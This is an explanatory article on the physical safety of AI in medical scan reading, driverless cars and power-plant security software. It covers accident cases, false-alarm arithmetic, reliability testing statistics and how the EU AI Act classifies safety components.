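# Physical safety of AI in healthcare, vehicles and energy infrastructure, including security systems that can shut down power plants

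## What does physical safety mean for AI in hospitals, vehicles and power plants?

Physical safety means preventing injury to people and damage to property and the environment. It became a concern for artificial intelligence once developers used AI models where errors can injure people, such as in software that reads medical scans, driverless cars, and programs that run industrial equipment or defend it against intruders. Engineers had long had methods for making dangerous machines safe, but most of those methods assume that a designer can specify in advance what the machine will do, so they are poorly suited to models that learn their behaviour from data.

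Physical safety is narrower than "AI safety" as people often use the term. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, worked with seven other agencies to write guidance on AI in industrial plants. In that guidance, safety covers death, injury, occupational illness and damage to equipment, property or the environment, but not bias, fairness or harmful text. The guidance concerns operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, rather than office IT.

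### From an output to an injury

A model's output is only information, such as a score, a label or a probability. It can hurt someone only if a person or machine acts on it, the action creates a hazard (a condition that can cause harm), and someone is exposed to that hazard.

AI that helps read medical scans can contribute to a patient's injury if it misses a tumour. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. For half of them, software sorted the breast scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. If such software gave a low score to a scan with a small tumour, a single radiologist might see no warning and miss the tumour too. The clinic would then send an all-clear letter, and the woman would have no reason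 to come back before her next appointment. The hazard is the untreated cancer, and the injury is any harm the delay causes. Radiologists can also miss tumours without software. In the trial, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group with ordinary double reading, a difference small enough to be chance.

In a driverless car, a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and a dangerous action within seconds. In March 2018 a test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never became "pedestrian", because the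 design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane, so the car kept driving. The software placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 43 miles an hour.

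An injury involving an AI system does not prove that the system made an error. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation into the probable cause, which might be the software, conditions on the street, or both.

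Researchers are designing security software that could stop a generator. In a hypothetical case, such software monitors the network of a gas-fired power station. At three in the morning it records a remote login from an unfamiliar address, then a change to a controller's code. Both are the work of a contractor who is fixing a fault and has told nobody. The software calculates a high probability of an intruder and resets the controller, which disconnects the generator from the grid. The sudden loss of power could harm people who need the electricity, and the abrupt change of load on heavy machinery could injure anyone standing near it.

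*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) lists signs from which a defensive program would infer an attack, including unusual remote access, controller reprogramming, failed logins and deviations in the physical process. Ordinary maintenance produces several of the same signs. In the model used in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), the defender can keep watching or reset a supervisory computer, an industrial process or the entire system.

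### Advice and action

The scan reader marks images for a doctor, who looks at the marks and decides, while the car acts directly. A security program can either advise or act, depending on whether its owner lets it send commands or only alerts. CISA and ASD's ACSC make a similar distinction between passive and active AI. One of their examples is a maintenance program that can read plant data but can't change anything. It recommends when to service a machine, and engineers can put the recommendation through their usual procedure for approving changes. The agencies warn that active systems that directly influence control call for more caution, because problems can escalate before any operator notices.

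The line between AI that acts on its own and AI that a person oversees is not firm. Software that sends a scan to one radiologist instead of two has acted by removing a check. Uber's car acted on its own, but it had a person on board to supervise it. The NTSB found that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, including most of the last six seconds. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. By then, the software had registered an emergency for a full second without sounding an alert.

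So a driver or control-room operator is a safeguard only if they have enough warning, have enough time to act, and are somewhat inclined to doubt the machine. That inclination may well fade as the machine keeps working reliably. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect operators who rely too heavily on AI to miss what the AI misses and to lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

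A system that looks for danger can miss a real danger (a false negative) or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false positive). Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by changing the threshold at which the alarm goes off, but this increases the other kind, and false alarms can be more serious than they seem.

Unnecessary braking can injure people in self-driving cars. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises a review of US workplace injury data by the news site TechCrunch. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Drivers for Zoox, another robotaxi company, described abrupt stops for road debris that did not exist. Zoox replied that hard braking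 is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal given the millions of miles its fleet had driven. That may be so, but some drivers suffered whiplash when there was apparently nothing to avoid.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they built in a pause called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the human took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. At Tempe the car covered about 19 metres in that second. Braking within the software's limits could no longer have prevented the collision, but it could have slowed the car, so the delay probably made the crash worse. The design also did not allow hard braking only to make a crash less severe, a rule that Uber later changed.

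False alarms are also far more common than most people expect when the danger is rare. If 5 of 1,000 people are ill, a test that detects 80 percent of the ill and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy will find 4 of the ill people and flag about 50 healthy ones. About 50 of the 54 people flagged are therefore healthy. This can happen even with a reasonably good test, because there are so many more healthy people that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than a high detection rate among the ill.

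In general, let *p* be the share of cases in which the danger is real (the base rate), *s* the share of real dangers that the system catches and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags. The fraction of alarms that are true is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the numbers above, this comes to about 7 percent. Lowering *f* helps a great deal. Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI support caught 80.5 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Among the same 1,000 people, those rates would give 4 true alarms and about 15 false ones. This ratio is acceptable in breast screening because an alarm leads to further examination, which is unpleasant but seldom dangerous.

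False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for a power plant than for the Swedish screening, because hostile events are a tiny fraction of what happens on a plant's network and the response to an alarm may be a shutdown. If 5 events in a million were hostile, a security program as accurate as the Swedish screening would catch 4 of them and raise 15,000 false alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. They say the effects of alarm errors include needless downtime and strain on operators, who may make further mistakes while distracted.

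### Inside a plant's control system

How a plant shuts down depends on how it runs. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the control loop as the basic unit. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as boiler pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, makes the correction. The loop then repeats, with each cycle taking anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

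The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that engineers program for a particular process. Operators monitor the process and can change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. In larger plants, a supervisory computer coordinates many controllers and sends them their targets. An AI program can work at several levels of this system. It might advise the operator, or it might send set points itself, in which case its errors reach the valves without a person checking them first.

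Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants typically have a further layer, the safety instrumented system. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined limit. Engineers call this a safety function, meaning an action intended to prevent or limit physical harm. (EU law uses a related term, "safety component", which has its own legal meaning.) Historically, engineers kept the safety instrumented system physically separate from the ordinary controls, with no connection between them, so that a failure of the controls could not disable the protection. Some newer designs let the two communicate, though NIST notes that the safety part must still meet the same engineering standard. If an AI optimiser sends an absurd set point to a boiler, the safety system should bring the boiler to a safe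 state when the pressure reaches a limit that the optimiser cannot change.

A trip is an automatic stop or disconnection of equipment by its protection system. For example, a turbine trips if it spins too fast, and a generator trips if it has an electrical fault. A spurious trip is a mistaken shutdown, one that no danger justified. After a conventional trip, staff can look up which measurement crossed which limit. They could not do this at the imaginary power station, because the security program stopped the generator based on an inference about who was logged in, while every pressure and temperature in the plant was normal.

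### When "off" is dangerous

The safe state of a system is the condition in which it poses the least danger. For a metal press, that means being stopped, because a stopped press can't crush a worker's hand. A machine that stops when it fails is called fail-safe. This approach works so well for presses, saws and conveyor belts that it is easy to equate "off" with "safe".

Ventilators, cars and power generators can endanger people if they stop suddenly, so they need to be fail-operational, meaning that after a fault they keep working at a reduced level until a person or a backup can take over. Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient within minutes, so after a fault it might switch to its battery and sound an alarm. A car that stops in a motorway lane exposes its passengers to fast traffic. Supply on a power grid has to match demand continuously, so when one generator drops out the others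 have to make up the difference, and losing a large one can start a cascading blackout. For industrial plants, NIST describes stepping down from full automation to emergency operation, with operators more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation.

A machine's safe state can also change from moment to moment. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car could not stop in time and hit the pedestrian. Autoblog (2023) reported that it then pulled over, as programmed, and dragged the person 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the software was programmed to pull over or stay put depending on features of the collision, such as the impact's location and apparent severity. Fortune (2023) quoted the company as saying that the software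 had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but here the safe state was to stay still because a person was on the ground in front of the bumper.

Choosing the safe state therefore depended on perception and was open to the same errors as driving. A simpler rule, to stop whenever something is wrong, avoids that mistake but brings back the other one, sudden stops. Some of the sudden stops in Mogg's account happened after an internal fault shut down all of the car's autonomous systems.

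### Safety and security

Safety means preventing injury, whatever the cause. Security means resisting attackers, and in an office it mostly protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In a plant, safety depends partly on security, because an intruder who alters an alarm limit or interferes with a safety system can get people killed.

Safety and security can also conflict. The usual remedy for a suspicious office computer is to disconnect or restart it, which may lose some work. In a plant, that computer may be holding a valve at the right opening. According to NIST, plant operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and even a momentary interruption may be unacceptable. NIST's rule for such conflicts is that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." This can be hard to apply because leaving a real intruder at the controls can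 impair safety too. The design in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* puts a separate check between the learned part of the program and the plant. Before any defensive action goes ahead, the check compares it with the plant's constraints, change rules and recorded approvals, and determines whether staff could reverse it.

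## How safe must such a system be, and how much testing would show it?

No machine is perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how often it may fail. Engineers, road regulators, medical regulators and grid operators decide this differently, and only some of their targets are numbers that a test could confirm.

### Four kinds of target

Industrial engineers set limits on how likely a safety function is to fail. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove. For functions needed once a year or less, such as most emergency shutdowns, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

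| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For example, a SIL 2 shutdown valve must have less than a 1 in 100 chance of failing to close when the plant needs it. These limits apply only to dangerous failures, which for a shutdown function normally means a failure to act. An unnecessary shutdown, or spurious trip, usually doesn't count because engineers treat stopping as safe. A system could therefore meet SIL 4 and still stop the plant every week. But 2023 guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, counts spurious failures of a nuclear site's computer systems among the events that could start an accident.

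Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses US figures for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. This benchmark changes over time; the death rate was 1.73 in 1994. Alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, so a car that only matched the average would probably be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a dilemma about releasing the cars early. They might improve sooner and save more lives overall, but public anger over a crash by an immature car could stop the industry.

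Medical regulators weigh a device's probable benefit against its probable harm, so no single required failure rate applies to all devices. An AI system that reads scans and misses one cancer in five may still be worth using if radiologists miss as many without it. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example that surgery by humans goes wrong often enough that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk in many cases.

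Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which means they plan for the grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as a generator, a power line or a transformer. The rule does not limit how often an element may fail, but it relies on elements mostly failing one at a time. If twenty power stations ran the same security software and an error in it shut them all down at once, the basic rule would not cover the loss.

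The security program at the imaginary gas-fired station would need separate targets for missed intruders and mistaken shutdowns. The station's owner might require it to miss fewer than 1 intrusion in 100 and order no more than one mistaken shutdown in ten years.

### From a target to a number of trials

Suppose that a safety function fails with probability *p* each time the plant needs it, and that each trial is independent of the others. The probability that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A tester who has seen *n* successes and no failures wants to rule out a failure probability of *p* or worse. For 95 percent confidence, *n* has to be large enough that a function this bad would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean run:

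(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(20) / −ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, −ln(1 − *p*) is very close to *p*, and ln(20) is very close to 3, so

*n* ≈ ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

A SIL 2 function must fail less than once in 100 demands, so *p* is 0.01 and the tester needs about 3/*p*, or 300, demands without a failure. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number rises to 460. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives matching figures for every level, from 30 failure-free demands for SIL 1 to 30,000 for SIL 4.

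*CORE-RL* (2026) applies this arithmetic to machine-learning policies trained by trial and error. In its example, about 45 failure-free episodes are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that a policy fails in less than 5 percent of episodes.

Even a good system can easily fail at least once during a test. A function that fails once in 200 demands is twice as good as the SIL 2 limit, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 demands without a failure. If it fails once, the tester needs about 470 demands in total rather than 300. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore uses two error rates to calculate the size of a test, one for accepting a bad system and one for rejecting a good one. To give this function an 80 percent chance of passing, while keeping the same 95 percent chance of rejecting a bad one, the tester would need to plan for roughly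 1,900 demands and allow up to 12 failures.

For systems that run continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. To show that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, a tester needs 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand copies could do this in about three and a half years, but only if they were identical, ran under the same conditions and someone recorded every failure.

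The owner of the gas-fired station would need about 300 intrusions, all detected, to support the first target. The second would take 30 years without a mistaken shutdown, or one year at 30 similar stations. This evidence is easier to collect than evidence from intrusions, because the program can run in an advisory role while staff count the shutdowns it would have ordered.

### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock used the same formula for driverless cars. They set *p* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so 3/*p* is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

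Even the figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance on average, so a driverless car exactly as safe as they are would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people, allowing for some deaths. If the true death rate were 20 percent lower than the human rate, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If it were 5 percent lower, the test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before release, that driverless cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. Robotaxi companies have since driven far more miles, but much of that evidence comes from cars already carrying the public.

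### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini had made a more general version of this argument 23 years earlier. They considered requirements such as the one for airliners, under which a catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict target is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But showing that a system meets the target by the 3/*p* rule would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

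They preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees the system run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give the system even odds of lasting another 1,000. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Better statistics cannot avoid this, because a short test without failures doesn't contain much information.

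Testers could find and fix faults as they go, but the returns diminish because the faults that show up often are removed first, leaving those that rarely show up. In one set of data from a command and control system, testers had run the software nearly twelve times as long by its 130th failure as by its 40th, but the estimated average time to the next failure was less than four times as long. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

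A developer's track record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is only 11 in 12. Running two separately written programs side by side improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, because inputs that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. This is likely to be a problem for AI models too, especially if they are trained on the same data.

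Littlewood and Strigini argued that people could not know that software was very reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. They did not claim that such software was impossible. Telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system, much the same limit that Littlewood and Strigini found in British guidelines from 1991. Demonstrating that level by testing takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, at 99 percent confidence. When a reactor needs more protection, ONR currently expects a second system made of simple hardware. The Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 million. Its builders reached that figure by multiplying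 1 in 1,000 for the primary protection system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one, arguing that the secondary system was simple and hardware-based.

IEC 61508 relies more on development methods than on measured failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that software inherits the SIL of its safety function, but the standard recommends development methods for that software rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate the corresponding failure rate. They knew of only a few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated that rate. A SIL 3 label on software therefore often shows that its developers followed certain procedures, without anyone having measured how often it fails.

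### Test cases and real use

The 3/*p* rule works only if the test cases are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that developers often have existing test cases that do not follow the distribution of real use. ONR tells its inspectors that statistical tests should reflect how often each kind of demand occurs, and that every test should start with the system in the same state. The test cases must also be independent, so 300 video frames of one cyclist do not count as 300 trials. A model that recognises the cyclist in the first frame will probably do so in the next.

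Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter still and say that the two distributions must be identical. They describe software that enters a hidden maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, and doesn't perform its safety function while in that mode. The old records contain no such inputs, so they show an excellent history. If the combination occasionally occurs at a new site, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs at the two sites are otherwise the same. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

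This condition is more practical if read to mean that a test result holds for the situations testers sampled and becomes weaker as real use moves away from them. An AI system that read scans well at one hospital may do worse at another with different machines or patients. Taken literally, the condition would disqualify nearly every test of a driverless car, because no two days of traffic are the same.

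Security software is particularly hard to test because its most important inputs come from people who want it to fail. If the owner of the gas-fired station hired specialists to stage 300 intrusions and the program caught them all, this would show only that it catches that kind of intrusion. A real attacker would look for another kind, and would need to find only one that works. Ladkin and Littlewood make a similar point about the maintenance mode, which a malicious insider who knew the combination could use to keep the software out of action almost continually.

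### Updates and retraining

Test results also apply only to the version tested. Strigini wrote that the reasoning behind the RAND calculation is right, but that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes (mailing-list message quoted in Jones, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025).

Most software changes probably improve the software, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit. They also argued that the only way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. ONR requires developers to correct any failure they find in dynamic testing and then retest the new version.

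With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to one module doesn't affect the others, and so keep some of the earlier test evidence. Retraining an AI model usually changes a large share of its numerical parameters at once, so the engineer may not be able to identify any part that is unchanged. A model retrained to recognise people who cross away from a crosswalk might become slightly worse at recognising motorcycles, even if its average score rises.

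Frequent software updates make this a practical problem. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, a fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month, and it needs 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human injury rate. If the company releases new driving software every month, no version will drive far enough. The company could add up the miles from several versions, but only by assuming, without testing, that each version is at least as safe as the last.

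### Other kinds of evidence

An ONR research report concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately, so developers add other evidence to their test results.

A company could count events that are more common than deaths, such as crashes. Putting an upper limit on the crash rate takes only 1.6 million miles without a crash, which 100 cars could drive in about a month. The company could then reasonably argue that fewer crashes mean fewer deaths, but this assumes that crashes are about as likely to be fatal when software drives as when a person does. Software might avoid nearly every minor collision in a car park and still fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. The figures for human drivers are also unreliable. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 percent of crashes and 25 percent of injuries go unreported, so a company that reports every bump may look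 less safe than it is.

Simulation can cover millions of miles in days, and Kalra and Paddock list it among the alternatives to road tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends it as a supplement because labelled real data takes so long to collect. But simulated miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulation resembles the road. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and a simulator built on the same assumption would have contained no such pedestrians. The 45 episodes in *CORE-RL* were simulated, so they put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator, not in a physical machine.

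Bayesian methods let an assessor count earlier evidence, but a cautious starting belief barely reduces the testing needed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials with *k* failures, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 300 failure-free demands give about 0.3 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the failure probability is below 1 percent, the assessor needs 298 failure-free demands, compared with 299 without the Bayesian starting belief. Stronger starting beliefs would cut this number, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those beliefs. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of operation that a system will typically last a million hours must have more or less believed that at the outset.

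*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests a better source for such beliefs. Careful examination of requirements, specifications and code can support a probability that the software has no serious faults, though it can't measure a failure rate. Software without such faults will not fail seriously however long it runs. The paper adds that certifiers will still want guarantees in case there are faults. This approach looks mostly unusable for AI models. The developers of a scan reader, for example, already know that it misses some cancers, so nobody can start from the belief that it is free of faults.

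Mathematical proof can reduce the amount of testing needed by ruling out failure on some of a program's inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure probability below 1 in a billion by sampling alone would take 3 billion runs without a failure. If a proof rules out failure for all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, the program can fail on up to one in a million of the remaining inputs and still meet that target. Showing this takes only 3 million runs on those inputs without a failure. The calculation depends on knowing how often each input occurs, and the paper leaves uncertainty about that to future work. A proof also applies only to the plant as described, and the description may leave out events such as a contractor logging in unannounced.

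## Which AI systems does the law treat as safety-critical, and who owes the duties?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a general law on AI that places its heaviest safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The United States has no equivalent and leaves the matter mostly to each industry's regulator. Under the EU law, software that reads breast scans is normally high-risk. Much of the software in a driverless car is too, although few of the Act's duties apply to cars. The security program at the imaginary gas-fired station is harder to classify, and its status may depend partly on how its maker describes it.

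### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route covers products that already have EU safety rules. Annex I of the Act lists these laws, which cover medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, cars, aircraft, machinery and several other products. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product's rules require an independent body to check the product before sale. An AI system that reads medical scans is itself a medical device and normally needs such a check.

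The second route covers the uses listed in Annex III. One is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list is closed, so this route does not cover an unlisted use, however dangerous, until the EU adds it. Oil pipelines and hydrogen plants, for example, are not on the list.

A high-risk AI system can be sold or used only after it meets certain requirements. A provider cannot avoid high-risk status just by putting a person in charge of the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, because it does not change the system's purpose. At most, it helps a provider show that the system qualifies for the Act's exemption for minor jobs,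 such as preparing files.

### What counts as a safety component

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". Article 3(14) of the Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property.

The first test is about purpose. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add that a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The provider therefore has a good deal of control over whether a component meets this test.

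It has much less control over the second test, which is about the consequences of a fault. The Commission gives the example of AI that adjusts the flame in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only learns when to turn the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

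The amendment wrote this distinction into Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance, where safety is not involved. Paragraph 1b, which matters a great deal for the gas-fired station, brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

### Dates, medical devices and vehicles

The amendment also postponed the start of the duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. Companies had been waiting for official "harmonised" standards because a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed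 deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear how this exemption will apply to AI models that developers retrain every few months. Retraining leaves a model's architecture and purpose the same, so a provider could argue that it does not change the design.

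Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's requirements as well as those of their own sector's law. For products in Section B, the Act does little more than label them high-risk, and its requirements are supposed to be applied through their sector's law.

| AI system | Place in the Act | Source of the AI requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | Annex I, Section A | AI Act, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
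| Driving software | Annex I, Section B | Vehicle approval law, once the EU adds them | No fixed date |
| Safety component of a machine | Annex I, Section B (since July 2026) | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission adds them | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in electricity supply | Annex III | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

Medical devices remain in Section A, but the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already protects patients at least as well as the AI Act does. It may then remove the overlapping duties. A manufacturer of software that reads medical scans therefore knows when its duties start, but not yet exactly which ones it will have.

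Vehicles were in Section B from the beginning. The Commission's draft lists lane assistance as a safety component, even if the carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, because sudden wrong steering could cause a collision. A carmaker's duties will still come from vehicle approval law. The amendment lets member states allow road tests of such systems under national rules, but they must first notify the Commission of those rules.

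### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a system for its own plant is both provider and deployer.

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Article 9 requires it to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, including identifying foreseeable risks from both proper use and misuse, reducing them, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify a failure rate, so a provider could choose a SIL 2 limit of one failure in 100 demands, or something weaker, but would have to defend the choice.

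Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. At the gas-fired station, such a log could show which logins and code changes led the program to reset the controller. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They do not have to approve every action in advance.

Article 15 requires the system to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Robustness may include backup or fail-safe plans, and security includes protection against people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model.

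The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Suspending a security program that guards a working power station could itself create a risk, and the Act has no special rule for this.

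Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure check their own compliance. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies.

Providers must also report serious incidents, including a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Because the disruption must be irreversible, if the program wrongly stopped the generator and engineers restarted it six hours later, the AI Act might not require anyone to report it unless it had hurt someone or caused serious damage. Regulators would then miss many of the mistaken shutdowns that could warn them of a worse one.

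### The draft guidelines on critical infrastructure

The Act leaves a lot to interpretation, so the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It had missed the original deadline of 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only classification, and guidance on the duties is to follow. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*, planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No report of a final version had appeared by early December.

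Even the final version will not be legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission. The draft also predates the amendment, so it quotes the earlier definition of a safety component and does not discuss the new paragraphs 1a and 1b.

For critical infrastructure, the Commission focuses on whether the AI itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. In paragraph 184 it limits safety components to systems with at least one of six functions:

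- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, such as abnormal operation;
- detecting a need for maintenance without which harm may follow;
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up;
- controlling or limiting harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs;
- reducing the consequences of harm, for example by ordering a "safe stop";
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

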